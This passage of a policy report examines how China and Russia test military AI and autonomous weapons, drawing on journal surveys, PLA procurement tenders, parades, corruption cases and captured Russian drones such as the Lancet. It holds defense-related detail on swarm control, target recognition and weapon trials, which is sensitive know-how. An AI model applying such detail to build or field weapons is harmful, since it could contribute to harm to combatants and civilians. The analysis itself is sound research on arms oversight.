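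Bresnick contrasts these fears with American accounts in which China has few qualms about military AI. The articles are good evidence that at least some Chinese specialists have qualms, but they don't show that the specialists want to slow down. Most of those Bresnick cites think emerging technologies could encourage preemptive strikes and arms races, yet they appear to favor developing the weapons anyway, as the PLA's best chance of winning. That fits the claim that rivalry pushes states to accept risks they can see. But nobody in the study describes a commander or a factory cutting a trial short to keep up with the United States.

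### What had changed by 2025

A newer survey from RAND, an American research organization, is *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026). It reviews more than 100 articles, including news reports and commentary, published between January 2024 and July 2025 in PLA media and in 16 academic journals where PLA researchers often publish. When the full text of a journal article was not online, the team worked from an abstract or summary. This limits what the survey can show about testing problems, because engineers tend to put their results in the abstract and their difficulties further down.

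Researchers still lacked data, including underwater recordings and realistic examples of complex air combat. They proposed collecting more, standardizing how different systems take measurements, designing algorithms that learn from small samples, and filling the gaps with synthetic data. Synthetic data is cheap to produce, but it can hide errors during testing. If engineers train a drone on simulated tanks and then test it on tanks from the same simulator, any mistake in the simulator affects both training and testing, so the drone will pass despite the mistake.

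Wang and colleagues found that scholars writing about trust pay a good deal of attention to the people who use the software. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College argues that a model can't take responsibility for its actions, so users must ask it appropriate questions and understand its limits. Others warn of "information cocoons", in which officers see only what the software has picked out and overlook other explanations. Scholars also worry that AI will make errors so unlike human ones that users miss them.

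The RAND study contains very little on testing. It cites a 2025 article by Ding Haibin and Cui Jun, who designed a platform for combining equipment test data from different sources so that more people can use it. It also mentions a framework from the PLA Army Research Institute for grading how vulnerable AI systems are. The data platform would address one of the complaints in Bresnick's survey, though the published design doesn't show that anyone has built it. Zhong, Zhang and Wu designed their operational test at a PLA unit in Beijing during the same period. So at least a few people in and around the PLA had moved from asking for test methods to proposing them.

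The writers Bresnick surveyed worried a lot about escalation and loss of control, while RAND found little about either. This difference doesn't necessarily reflect a larger change between the two surveys. RAND offers three possible explanations for finding so little: PLA researchers may not be interested in these risks or appreciate them, they may discuss them only in classified or internal journals, or they may leave them to civilian experts.

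A fourth explanation, which seems at least as likely, is that the two studies sampled different people. Bresnick searched a large Chinese academic database for articles that mentioned AI or machine learning together with terms such as "weapon", "deterrence" or "strategic stability". That search was bound to find strategists, whose work involves writing about escalation. The journals in RAND's study include *Acta Armamentarii*, *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Control Theory and Applications*, where a typical author is trying to make a tracking algorithm work. Such an author might be very worried about escalation and still have no reason to mention it there.

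The subject also came up in RAND's sample, as a concern about the other side's weapons. Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology warned that autonomous weapons would lower the threshold for military intervention by a "hegemonic country", a phrase that in PLA writing usually means the United States.

The shortage of data is a firmer finding because it appeared in both surveys despite their different samples. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Nouwens, 2025) also lists a lack of trustworthy datasets among the main obstacles to AI in command systems, along with bias, poor reliability and political risk. It is harder to judge whether China still lacks test standards. RAND did not treat testing as a separate subject, so the absence of complaints about standards in its work doesn't mean that they have stopped.

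### What Russian testers have published

The Russian record on testing is thinner. *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025) compares Chinese and Russian military writing on AI from 2014 to 2024. It identifies seven core assumptions in the Russian debate and six in the Chinese one, none of which concerns testing. The Russian writers discuss automated command, robots, information superiority and deterrence. Some expect AI to make weapons 5 to 15 times more effective, though others recognize that autonomous combat robots will take 10 to 15 years to develop.

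In 2021, the best-known Russian journal, *Voennaya Mysl* ("Military Thought"), published an article on the safety of AI in military systems and another on AI by the theorist Vasily Burenok. *Russian Thinking on the Role of AI in Future Warfare* (Fink, 2021), written for the NATO Defense College, reviewed Burenok's article. *Problems of Using Artificial Intelligence Systems in Military Affairs* (Burenok, 2021), published elsewhere, set out eight problems that such systems raise under the laws of war. Conferences seem to focus on practical matters. According to Bendett, a July 2022 discussion of robotics at the defense ministry's ERA technology park focused on getting the technology into use. Bendett also wrote in 2023 that Russian military researchers closely follow how neural networks are trained but don't discuss it openly, and that the detailed arguments probably continue in classified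 settings.

At ERA, Zayara, Nazarov and Zaitseva (2023) observed in *A Functional-Cognitive Approach to Testing Artificial Intelligence Technologies* that acceptance trials for ground robots concentrate on the robot's performance figures. They proposed testing the AI as a complex ability, which testers would break down into parts. In a follow-up, Zayara and Zaitseva (2023) argued that AI should go through trials like every other function of a machine. This was probably not yet universal practice, since they saw a need to argue for it.

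The frankest article is Abrosimov's *The Principles of Weapon Samples Tests with the Use of Machine Learning* (2024), subtitled "Polemical Notes". Abrosimov, who draws on practical experience of testing such systems for defense, found no generally accepted methods, or even principles, for testing weapons that use machine learning. Abrosimov reviewed 14 documents from Russia's standards committee on AI, and none gave a general approach to such testing. The state standard on product trials dates from 1981. Testers have established methods for assessing firepower, reliability and survivability, but not for assessing autonomy, adaptability and safety in combat.

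Abrosimov's admission is more specific than the complaints in Bresnick's survey, and it comes with proposals. Abrosimov accepts that a trained system will sometimes err and that nobody can test it in all combat conditions, and therefore proposes that testers try to make it fail. They would use data that differs from the training data in kind as well as quantity, including images with a single pixel altered to fool the software. Experts on the trials commission would judge how the system reached its decisions as well as whether they were right.

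Abrosimov also wants trials to concentrate on what a weapon must not do, such as fire on its own side. Abrosimov argues that the number of forbidden situations is manageable, a few dozen at most, while the possible uses in combat are almost endless. The idea is practical, but the count is too low. Firing on friendly vehicles counts as one situation, but the vehicles might be muddy, half hidden, seen at night or captured from the enemy, and a drone that passes the test in one of these conditions may fail in another.

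Abrosimov also proposes a more worrying principle, that missing an important event is worse than raising a false alarm. That makes sense for a sensor that alerts a guard, but in a weapon that selects its own targets, a false alarm can mean an attack on an ambulance. Abrosimov lists the damage that errors might cause to personnel, friendly equipment and the surroundings, but doesn't mention civilians, whom the Chinese authors did worry about.

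Gorsky, Polushkin and Ermolenko (2024) tried to derive a score from trials in *An Integrated Approach to Artificial Intelligence Systems Testing*, published in the same journal as Abrosimov. They compared simulation, trials on a range, and field trials in natural conditions. Simulation is safe and cheap but unrealistic, while field trials are realistic but costly and less safe. Gorsky and his co-authors would combine all three, giving most of the weight to range and field trials, but concede that the expense may lead a customer to choose only one of those two.

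Their suggested rule scores a system on recognizing objects, getting past obstacles, and finding and tracking targets. The system passes if all three scores are at least 0.9. If two scores pass and the third is between 0.8 and 0.9, testers repeat the third test. Any worse result is a failure.

The rule is only a proposal, and it has serious weaknesses. The sample scheme scores the recognition of obstacles and targets only in simulation, which the paper itself rates low for accuracy and realism. Each score is also a weighted average that includes speed, so a fast system could pass even if it recognized fewer than nine in ten targets.

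The worked example also contains two errors. Gorsky and colleagues convert the time a robot takes into a figure that penalizes slowness, but then use the unconverted figure in the sum, and they swap two of the weights. Correcting both errors lowers the robot's score for movement from 0.86 to 0.82. The robot would still need a retest, so the outcome doesn't change, but evidently neither the authors nor the journal checked the arithmetic closely.

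Russian developers have combat data, which Chinese authors say China lacks. CSIS reports that in 2025 the Russian military began systematically collecting drone video, operator telemetry and strike results, partly to create labeled data for AI. This could improve testing as well as training. But strike footage mainly records what human pilots chose to attack, so it is less useful for testing whether software would avoid attacking a civilian vehicle such as a tractor.

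### How much a journal article can prove

The main reason to trust this writing is its audience. Bresnick thinks the Chinese authors are unlikely to misrepresent the technology deliberately, because they write mainly for other Chinese defense experts. A false claim meant to fool the United States would also mislead China's own engineers. This argument seems right for technical articles, but less so for the PLA's official newspaper.

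Even an honest author can be wrong. Many of those in Bresnick's survey don't work for the PLA, and even insiders may not know about the latest systems or have permission to write about them. This is a particular problem for claims about testing, because military standards can be secret. An academic who writes that China has no standard for testing swarms may simply never have seen one. Abrosimov's claim is stronger because Abrosimov names the documents, so anyone with access can check them, but it also covers only the available literature.

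Censorship probably reduces the number of complaints. Authors leave things out to protect their careers, and the authorities can remove whole publications from the databases that foreigners search. But authors who want funding have a reason to exaggerate problems. The vice chairman of China's sensor industry alliance, whose writing is included in Bresnick's survey, wrote that Chinese sensors were well below the best foreign ones and that the state should therefore fund companies working on sensor materials. Chinese sensors may well have been that far behind, but the alliance's members stood to gain from the claim. Researchers have a milder version of the same incentive, because a paper that offers a new method needs a problem for the method to solve. There is no reason to expect the omissions and the exaggeration to cancel out.

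Articles also don't reliably describe what armed forces do. Wang and colleagues warn that academic findings may not represent the PLA's practice, and they had no good way to tell which articles were influential. Puranen and Kukkola write that the debates in Russian military journals don't entirely match how the defense ministry plans and prepares for war.

Counting complaints is a poor way to compare countries. Bresnick notes that the American military appears to face many of the same difficulties with trustworthy AI and data. To show from journals that China tests worse, a researcher would have to search American journals with the same terms, read the articles in the same way, and account for Americans' greater freedom to complain.

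Even so, a specific complaint is evidence of a gap. When missile engineers ask for a standard test dataset, they probably lack one or have one that isn't reaching the people who need it. The complaint also shows that someone close to the work knows what good testing requires and wants it. An army in which nobody had noticed the problem would produce no such articles, and would probably be more dangerous. Analysts who quote Chinese worries as proof that China is either careless or careful are using only half of the evidence.

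When specialists name a remedy in their complaints, outsiders can also watch for it in later papers. If Chinese authors are still asking for a missile dataset several years from now, the gap has probably lasted. If they start reporting results on a shared dataset, someone has built one. If they stop mentioning the subject, the problem may have been solved or become secret, and outsiders won't be able to tell which from the journals.

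## Chinese procurement records, parades and trials

The PLA has to buy any simulator or test dataset that it wants but can't make, and it advertises many of its purchases. Its tenders may therefore reveal gaps that engineers have stopped mentioning in journals, along with specifications and deadlines for filling them. Tenders record what the PLA wanted, but they are a poor guide to what it received. Parades and air shows confirm that hardware exists, but spectators can't tell how well it works.

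### More than 9,000 requests

Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals (invitations for companies to bid for a contract) that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The three CSET researchers found them by searching a larger collection of procurement documents for keywords and having OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini judge which ones concerned AI. The model also translated each document into English and extracted the main details. The researchers then read a large subset themselves, referring back to the Chinese text.

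The study gives no error rate for the model's sorting, and its definition of "AI-related" is broad. The definition excludes medical systems but otherwise covers any purchase that might involve AI, including hardware that could run it, data collection or labeling, virtual-reality equipment and smart manufacturing. Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025), a report from a data company, found only 1,617 tenders under two Chinese keywords for "smart" and "intelligence", in records going back to 2020. The same project may also appear more than once in the CSET collection, as an early notice of intent and later as an open tender. So the figure of 9,000 doesn't measure how much military AI China is buying.

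It is also impossible to work out how many of the requests succeeded. CSET has collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from the same two years, but dividing awards by requests wouldn't give the success rate if some requests are duplicates and the PLA doesn't announce every award.

Many of the requests were for decision support systems. The PLA wanted software that would gather news, social media and business data, display world events on a map, and predict unrest. It also wanted a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Probasco and colleagues point out that this kind of system can quickly pass target data from sensors to weapons. The published description doesn't specify whether the aircraft would carry weapons or who would choose their targets.

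Most of the targeting requests concerned finding, identifying and tracking objects, and a few concerned assessing damage after a strike. The PLA asked for software to spot camouflaged soldiers and to help missiles distinguish a target from background clutter. At sea, it was especially interested in identifying submarines from sonar recordings, which would reduce an important American advantage. It also asked for algorithms to determine satellites' orbits and detect anything unusual about them. Some of the space requests may have nothing to do with weapons. The Chinese word for "target", 目标, can also mean any object a sensor detects, and an "algorithm" for orbits may be ordinary physics. The researchers acknowledge this but included the doubtful cases.

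The study is least informative about the weapons that are hardest to test. It found no requests for major weapons systems, and it left most robots and autonomous vehicles for later reports. The researchers also had no information on how well any of the systems performed.

The findings are hard to check independently. The requests are no longer online, and the study quotes them without citing individual documents because they are sensitive. The researchers invite readers to contact them about sources, but readers can't look up the request for the 80-aircraft system themselves to see whether it required a test.

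*China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a Foreign Affairs article by CSET researchers, makes a stronger claim from the same kind of document. It concedes that state media may oversell new systems but argues that the PLA "is delivering", citing its development of drone swarms that can coordinate attacks. But a swarm in development has not yet been delivered, and a request for proposals is weak evidence even of development. Probasco and colleagues are more careful, and say that the requests don't show whether anyone produced a workable system that the PLA adopted.

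### What a short deadline means

The requests often gave contractors only three to six months, and most had relatively small budgets. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign that the PLA is experimenting with many cheap prototypes and doesn't expect all of them to succeed. That seems right. A prototype is meant to show whether an idea is worth testing properly, so it doesn't need thousands of trials.

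Some of the deadlines probably mean even less, because the requests include security cameras and more than 130 pairs of translation glasses, which a supplier may already have in stock.

A short deadline would be worrying if the product went straight from the contractor to the troops. If a company had six months to deliver target-recognition software for a loitering munition and spent four of them writing it, two months would be left for testing. Showing an error rate below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 error-free trials, or 50 a day. A computer could run that many on recorded video in an afternoon, but firing 50 real munitions a day would be unrealistic for a small contract.

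An army that planned to spend two more years testing the software itself could have set the same deadline. To tell whether the PLA planned this, outsiders would need to know what happened after delivery, such as whether it paid for further trials, dropped the project, or ordered 5,000 munitions.

Many requests required bidders to have operated for at least three years, which suggests the PLA is a little cautious. The rule excludes untried companies, along with some good ones. Probasco and colleagues note that the requirement isn't universal, because the PLA has requested models from DeepSeek, an AI company founded in 2023. But these requests aren't necessarily exceptions, since the bidder may be an older company that builds a product around DeepSeek's model.

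The researchers also cite China's speed as a reason for the Pentagon to reform its purchasing. They call for responsible adoption and don't suggest cutting tests. Still, an American official who mistook China's prototyping for haste could cut tests in the false belief that China does the same.

### DeepSeek in tenders and patents

DeepSeek publishes large language models, programs that generate text and computer code, for others to download and adapt. Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of PLA procurement documents from a six-month period that called for tools based on these models. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, written for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, they report that private companies won most of the contracts.

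A Reuters investigation in October 2025 found a dozen tenders from that year indicating the use of DeepSeek, and one that mentioned Qwen, a rival model from Alibaba. The investigation was not fully independent of Jamestown's, because Jamestown gave Reuters its report in advance. Reuters couldn't verify all the tenders that Jamestown had seen.

It is hard to say what share of PLA purchasing this is. Cheung and Lau say the procurement portal publishes around 25,000 notices a day. Datenna has about 850,000 PLA procurement records since 2020. At that rate, the portal would publish as many in about five weeks. Either Datenna has a small fraction of the total or the two figures measure different things.

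The requests cover very different uses, so the statement "the PLA uses DeepSeek" is ambiguous. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, describes an August 2025 request for a system that would translate, write documents and analyze flight paths, and a separate request for a DeepSeek-based system to command a cluster of unmanned vehicles. An officer has time to correct a clumsy translation, but may not have time to correct a bad order to a group of drones.

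Patents are even weaker evidence, since an inventor can patent something without building it. Reuters found about two dozen tenders and patents for AI that lets drones recognize and track targets or fly in formation with little human intervention. One patent filing from Beihang University describes using DeepSeek to help drone swarms decide how to deal with small, slow aircraft. Reuters could not establish whether all the products existed.

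Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said in May 2025 that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would have needed 48 hours. Reuters couldn't verify this, and the human comparison is implausible because it allows only about 17 seconds per scenario, too little time for any military staff to assess a battle. At the claimed speed, the system averaged about five milliseconds per scenario. Unless it had an enormous number of processors, it can't have done much more than apply a quick scoring formula. The claim also omits how often the assessments were right.

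### Buying the means to test

A few of the requests in the CSET study concern testing. In one, the PLA wanted software to detect deepfakes (realistic fake images and videos made with AI). It asked for four detection models and three benchmark datasets, which are standard collections of examples for measuring how well a detector works. Missile engineers had asked for standard datasets in the journals, and at least one part of the PLA has tried to buy something similar for a different purpose.

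However, the deepfake request covered both the models and the benchmarks. A contractor that supplies both can easily choose examples on which its own models do well. The Pentagon requires independent test data. The PLA may have a similar rule, but the published description of the request doesn't include one.

The PLA also requested AI to stress-test encryption and a way to test algorithms meant to resist quantum computers. Another request was for a system that could take in feedback on simulations and support reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. McFaul and Bresnick found two requests from 2025. In March, a unit in Anhui Province asked for a cyber range, a closed network for practicing attacks and defense, that could work with DeepSeek. In July, the PLA asked for a powerful server to simulate a "demonstration and verification system", which the researchers think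 could be useful for modeling weapons.

Some specifications contain numbers that a tester could check. The PLA requested cameras with an "erroneous capture rate" of less than one in 10 million. If an erroneous capture means a mistaken match, proving this takes about 30 million trials without an error. That is feasible with faces, because comparing 10,000 photographs with one another produces nearly 50 million pairs, though the pairs are far from independent. Probasco and colleagues write that the cameras also had to identify a face turned 60 degrees to the side with "up to 97 percent accuracy". If the Chinese text has the same wording, a camera with 60 percent accuracy would meet the requirement.

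Nearly all of these tests run on computers. None of the requests in the study is for testing an autonomous weapon on a range, which is unsurprising because the study mostly left such weapons out and the PLA has no need to advertise for work that its own ranges and institutes already do.

Evaluations of language models are easier to find, because some researchers publish them. *Artificial Eyes*, a report by Recorded Future, a company that tracks security threats, covers models for military intelligence work. In 2024, researchers from the PLA's Academy of Military Science and elsewhere adapted a Meta model to analyze public information. They wrote that current language models "hallucinate", or make things up, too seriously to be used directly in this work. In 2023, others at the academy had proposed introducing such models gradually and then evaluating how well they worked. Gradual introduction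 limits the damage from errors, but if evaluation comes only afterwards, some errors will be found in real intelligence reports.

Cheung and Lau found more specific criticism of DeepSeek. Chinese defense researchers reported that response times fluctuated and that results were hard to reproduce when the network was under stress. One compact model sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. The researchers also reported that tests used samples too small for statistical confidence. A model that makes no bad target assignments in 20 simulated battles could still have a true error rate as high as 14 percent.

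This is some of the best public evidence on Chinese testing. It shows that some tests of military language models were inadequate and that Chinese researchers noticed, but not whether the PLA fielded the models anyway.

### Shown, tested, fielded and used

News reports often fail to distinguish between Chinese weapons that have been shown, tested, fielded or used. "Shown" means the public has seen the weapon, even if only as an empty shell on a truck. "Tested" means someone has run it in trials, "fielded" means ordinary units have it, and "used" means troops have fought with it. There is no public evidence that the PLA has used any of the systems below in combat.

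| System | Where China showed it | Public evidence of testing | Public evidence of fielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth drones that fly with piloted fighters | Beijing parade, 2025 | None disclosed at the parade | Official statement that all parade equipment was in service |
| Large underwater drones | Beijing parade, 2025 | None disclosed at the parade | The same official statement |
| Robot dogs and "wolves" | State media; Beijing parade, 2025 | Images of armed robot dogs in drills | The same official statement, for the wolves |
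| Norinco P60 ground vehicle | Company launch, 2025 | Claim of autonomous driving at 50 km/h | None at the launch |
| University swarm of over 200 drones | State television, January 2026 | Televised test | None; a university ran the test |
| Atlas drone swarm | State television, March 2026 | Televised demonstration | None in the broadcast report |
| Cloud Shadow strike drones | Zhuhai air show, 2026 | None reported from the show | Plans for mass production |
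| Hongshan control software | Zhuhai air shows, 2024 and 2026 | Demonstration flights in 2024 | None reported from the show |

The parade on September 3, 2025, displayed the most hardware at once. Chen Chuanren's *China Unveils New UCAV, CCA Designs In Victory Day Parade* counts two previously unseen uncrewed combat aircraft and two drones of the kind that accompany piloted fighters. SOFREP's *China's Victory Day Parade Was a Live-Fire Syllabus for Future War* lists uncrewed boats, underwater drones and a new "intelligent" tank, and doubts whether the tank's intelligence is ready for war. Semafor's *China military parade shows off AI weaponry* (2025) describes "robotic wolves" that can hunt down enemy soldiers, an ability the parade did not test.

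Two weeks earlier, Major General Wu Zeke had told reporters that all the equipment on display would be "active-duty main battle equipment". In *The Rapid Evolution of China's Air Power*, Aita (2025), a researcher at Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, relies on this statement to conclude that a new stealth drone is very likely entering mass production. Many Western analysts hadn't expected large numbers of the related FH-97 before 2029.

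The general's statement is some evidence, because many PLA officers would know if it was false. But "active-duty" could describe a drone that one unit has received for trials. The stealth drone also crossed the square on a truck, and a shell without an engine would have looked the same. Two months later, Kadidal (2025) judged in *China accelerates air combat modernisation* that China seems to have brought some new air capabilities into operation, so Aita may be right about at least part of the display.

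Aita also argues that China puts rapid expansion ahead of quality, while the United States refines its drones more cautiously. The parade is weak evidence for this. An American counterpart, the YFQ-42, first flew a week before the parade, but Aita gives no date for the Chinese drone's first flight, so readers can't compare how long each country spent on trials.

The Zhuhai air show, which opened on December 7, 2026, is both a sales event and a display of strength. Defense News' *The PLA super-sizes its weapons displays* (2026) lists the domestic public, foreign governments and export customers among the show's audiences. The weaponry hall has over 460 items, more than 30 percent of them new or upgraded, according to China Military Online's *Digital and Intelligent Military Equipment Takes Spotlight at Airshow China 2026* (2026). Exhibitors have good reason to show products early, and AsiaOne's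 *China displays swarm and strike drones at air show* (2026) reports that some systems are still prototypes.

The Cloud Shadow drones, from the state aircraft maker AVIC, look like the Iranian Shahed drones that Russia fires at Ukraine. Chinese state media say the drones can attack in autonomous swarms and that AVIC has designed production lines to make 10,000 a year, with a maximum of 100,000. State media also say the drones will get "continuous updates based on operational data". Each update would require retesting, and the PLA would have to track which version each drone carried. AsiaOne could not get a comment from AVIC.

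Two larger drones, the CH-7 and CH-9, seem to be further along. Zhao (2026), in *Combat drones to star at Zhuhai show*, reports that the maker promised to bring "full-scale operational units" to the show. That should rule out models, though the PLA hasn't necessarily accepted a working aircraft. Deng (2026), in *China's CH drone family showcases new frontiers at Airshow China 2026*, reports that the same product family will also include two cheap drones intended for mass production.

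Hongshan is software that coordinates drones, ground vehicles and boats, and can generate strike plans. *Upgraded China-made autonomous mission management system to debut at Airshow China 2026* (Liang, 2026) reports that its maker planned to send commands from Zhuhai to a base in Inner Mongolia, about 2,600 kilometers away, during the show. Song Zhongping, a Chinese military commentator, said two weeks before the show that the system seemed to have overcome communication delays. Even a flawless demonstration would test only the link and the software's response to commands, not the quality of the strike plans.

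Televised swarm trials are somewhat better evidence because they show drones flying. In January 2026, state television described a test by the PLA's National University of Defense Technology in which one soldier could control more than 200 drones, as Asia Society's *PLA Watch 14* (2026) and NDTV's *Chinese Army Showcases 200 Drone Swarm Controlled By Single Operator* both report. The soldier could not have supervised each drone closely, since looking at 200 drones for five seconds each would take nearly 17 minutes.

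China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state company, claims that one person can control a swarm of 96 drones. Its engineers claimed on state television that the drones could complete a mission together "even with zero signal", according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026). If the PLA armed such a swarm and let it attack without a signal, it would ignore the condition in China's UN papers that people can always suspend an attack.

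*Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026) summarizes an article in which CETC researchers warned that hundreds of drones flying together may look impressive without being effective in combat. They want swarms judged on qualities including survivability, awareness of their surroundings and decision-making. Viewers can't judge most of these qualities from a televised demonstration, such as the one in March 2026 of the Atlas swarm, which launches from a ground vehicle.

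Footage of drills shows what equipment ordinary troops have. In China Military Online's *When Drones Swoop* (2026), army drones scout and attack an uncrewed boat. But a pilot may have chosen the boat and flown the drone into it, in which case the drill is not evidence of autonomy.

Asia Society describes a navy drill that comes closer to operational testing. One side sent waves of attack drones at very low altitude toward ships, and the other tried to stop them with missiles. State television said the purpose was to test countermeasure equipment. Drills like this suggest the PLA can stage a fairly realistic trial against an active opponent, though outsiders would need to know how many drones got through and whether the attackers could choose their own tactics.

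The PLA also studies the war in Ukraine closely. The Star's *How quickly is China learning from the Ukraine war's latest drone tactics?* (2026) calls this the most systematic effort of any outside power, but notes the limits of learning from a war that China isn't fighting. The PLA can copy Ukrainian tactics and prepare for Russian-style jamming, but observing the war won't show how often its own software would mistake civilian vehicles for military ones.

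### Fraud and internal test results

In July 2023, the Central Military Commission's Equipment Development Department asked the public to report corrupt procurement going back to 2017. AFP's *Chinese military dept launches procurement corruption probe* (2023) says the department listed eight types of violation. The department also issued the PLA's standard for inspecting and accepting equipment that year. Its former director, Li Shangfu, had become defense minister and soon lost that job. The U.S. Army War College's *Corruption and PLA Generals* says bribery in the PLA likely takes two forms, paying for promotions and bribery in procurement and weapons development.

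In 2025, the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, banned 74 bid-evaluation experts and 116 suppliers within a few days for taking part in corrupt purchasing, according to Wei's *PLA Rocket Force bans nearly 200 suppliers, evaluators after corruption investigation*. The experts were supposed to judge companies' bids independently. They may not have been involved in testing what the companies delivered, so their removal is stronger evidence that suppliers were badly chosen than that trials were faked.

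Penalties in cybersecurity follow the same pattern. According to SecurityWeek, researchers at Natto Thoughts counted at least 21 enforcement actions between 2021 and 2026, for bidding misconduct rather than faulty products. The products may have worked, but it's also possible that investigators find bid-rigging easier to prove than defects, or that nobody tested the products properly.

Asia Times' *The rot eating at China's war machine* (2025) cites a report by Xuan Dong for the Institute for Security & Development Policy, which traces bribery, kickbacks and "substandard equipment" to the PLA's expanded procurement system. If substandard equipment reached the troops, the inspectors who accepted it either missed the faults or ignored them. But the charge is about military equipment in general, and includes no example of an autonomous weapon that passed a rigged test.

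Even modest dishonesty can make a test record useless. A drone that attacks the wrong target once in 20 flights has about a one in five million chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If the testers record only one failure in ten, the same drone appears to fail once in 200 flights and has a 22 percent chance of a perfect record. This calculation can't detect the missing failures because it is based only on what the testers recorded.

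The PLA's leaders may know less about their weapons than they think, because even an officer in Beijing with access to every trial report would depend on the honesty of the people at the test range. Repeating some trials with a different team, preferably one with no stake in the contract, would be a good check. The PLA may already do this in secret.

The bans show that the PLA is investigating, which should deter some fraud. They are a poor measure of how much fraud remains, because a stricter investigation produces more bans even if corruption is falling. They also reveal little about a banned organization's technical work. *China's Military Blacklists Elite Defense Universities*, from NTD, an outlet hostile to the Communist Party, reports that the Rocket Force barred Xi'an Technological University from its procurement in August 2024. That was nine months before the university's researchers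 announced their 48-second battle assessments. The ban is a reason to want that claim checked independently, although the arithmetic casts more doubt on it.

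## Russian autonomy as seen in captured drones and combat

The war in Ukraine has made Russian weapons easier to study, even though Russian writing about them has become scarcer. Ukraine collects the wreckage of Russian drones, reads their software when it can, and shows some of what it finds to journalists, whereas outsiders see most Chinese drones only in parades and on television. Samuel Bendett, an American specialist in Russian military technology, told Jacobsen in *How Ukraine Became the World's Most Recorded War* that much less information on Russian military AI is public now than before 2022. Russia's defense ministry announced a military AI center in 2022, and Bendett has heard nothing about it since.

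### What wreckage can prove

Investigators can examine an unexploded drone to answer some questions that official documents leave open. If it has no antenna, modem or cable, nobody was steering it when it came down. A powerful onboard computer means it could have run image recognition, and readable software may show which objects its developers trained it to find. But investigators would need records of many flights, not one wreck, to learn how often that type of drone attacks the wrong thing.

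The sample of captured drones also overrepresents failures, because most of them either failed to explode or were brought down by Ukrainian defenses.

The most thorough public study is Bondar's (2026) CSIS report, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. It draws on official Russian plans and laws, statements by Russian leaders and media, more than 150 Russian Telegram channels, and interviews with Ukrainian military personnel. Foreign experts on the Russian armed forces helped check the technical interpretations. The Telegram channels are especially useful because they include closed groups in which volunteer engineers discuss jamming and parts shortages.

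These sources have their own interests. Volunteers may exaggerate what their drones can do, and Ukraine benefits when Russian weapons alarm foreign governments. But the Ukrainians Bondar interviewed played down two of the four cases in the report, so they weren't simply trying to make Russia look dangerous.

Bondar also analyzed a public database in which Ukrainian military intelligence lists more than 5,350 electronic components from captured Russian weapons. Bondar counted 705 drone parts relevant to AI: 465 processors, 122 memory units and 118 sensors. US companies made nearly 57 percent of the processors. The count includes every processor that could theoretically run AI, so it is closer to an upper limit on Russia's AI hardware than to a measure of how much Russia uses. Bondar accepts that the parts alone don't confirm that a drone operated autonomously.

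### Kronshtadt's missing swarm

Kronshtadt, a private company that makes large reconnaissance drones, has promised far more autonomy than it is known to have delivered. In 2021 it presented the Grom, an uncrewed combat aircraft that was supposed to direct up to ten small drones. Some would scout and others would attack, and the group would share data, reassign tasks in flight and replace a lost leader. Kronshtadt named the small drones Molniya ("lightning"), but they are unrelated to the cheap Molniya that Russia now uses in Ukraine.

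In 2023 Kronshtadt announced a partnership with another manufacturer to develop swarm software. Bondar infers that the company's own efforts had failed. This is plausible, but companies also bring in partners when a project is going well. At an arms show in 2024, Kronshtadt presented only a new configuration of the Grom's airframe.

Bondar found no public evidence that Russia had ever used the swarm, and the Ukrainians interviewed couldn't confirm it either. This is a stronger sign that the swarm wasn't used than it would be for a Chinese system, because Russia is willing to send half-finished weapons into combat, and ten drones attacking together would leave witnesses and wreckage. Bondar concludes that the swarm probably never got past the concept stage. Kronshtadt may have flown one on a test range, but the swarm has almost certainly not reached the front. By August 2025, industry observers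 thought the company was heading for bankruptcy.

Orion, one of Kronshtadt's two main drones, also appears less autonomous than the company has claimed. Its chief executive said in 2021 that Orion was gaining autonomous features in stages. Ukrainian specialists who examined captured Orions found many commercial American parts but no advanced computer of the kind that onboard AI would usually need. Bondar considers Orion a conventionally piloted drone with limited automatic assistance.

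Mushtra-E, the Kronshtadt product most relevant to testing, retrains image-recognition software on footage from a unit's own drones. It automates every step, from collecting and checking the data to retraining the software and redeploying it. That would help a brigade whose enemy had just started hiding tanks under netting. It would also let the brigade change its recognition software very often, and the published steps don't include an independent test before each new version is used.

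### Who steers the Lancet

The Lancet is a loitering munition from ZALA Aero, a company linked to the arms maker Kalashnikov, and costs about $50,000. In a typical attack, a reconnaissance drone finds possible targets and sends video to a ground station, where operators pick one and send its coordinates and picture to the Lancet. The dispute is about whether an operator or the Lancet's software steers it during the last few seconds.

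According to Russian reports, newer Lancets recognize targets more accurately, aim at a vehicle's weak points and hit fast-moving targets. ZALA, for example, has said that Lancets struck Ukrainian naval drones. Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told Bondar that the flight path looked more like a pilot's than a computer's. Their opinion is useful evidence, but the video shows only how the drone moved, and good guidance software might fly much as a skilled pilot would.

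A Lancet operator said in an interview that he can switch on a feature called "Ira", which "takes over and does the job" in the final approach. Bondar connects the name to IRRA, software that ZALA uses in civilian drones to inspect energy infrastructure and spot fires, and suggests that the military drones use the same software. This is possible, but a similar name is weak evidence of shared code. Even if the software is the same, its civilian record wouldn't predict its performance in combat, where targets can hide or use decoys.

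Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* found no real confirmation of Russia's claim that it added AI to the Lancet in 2023, only promotional videos and Russian media reports. Even if "Ira" works as the operator described, it provides only terminal guidance.

### Molniya and cheap terminal guidance

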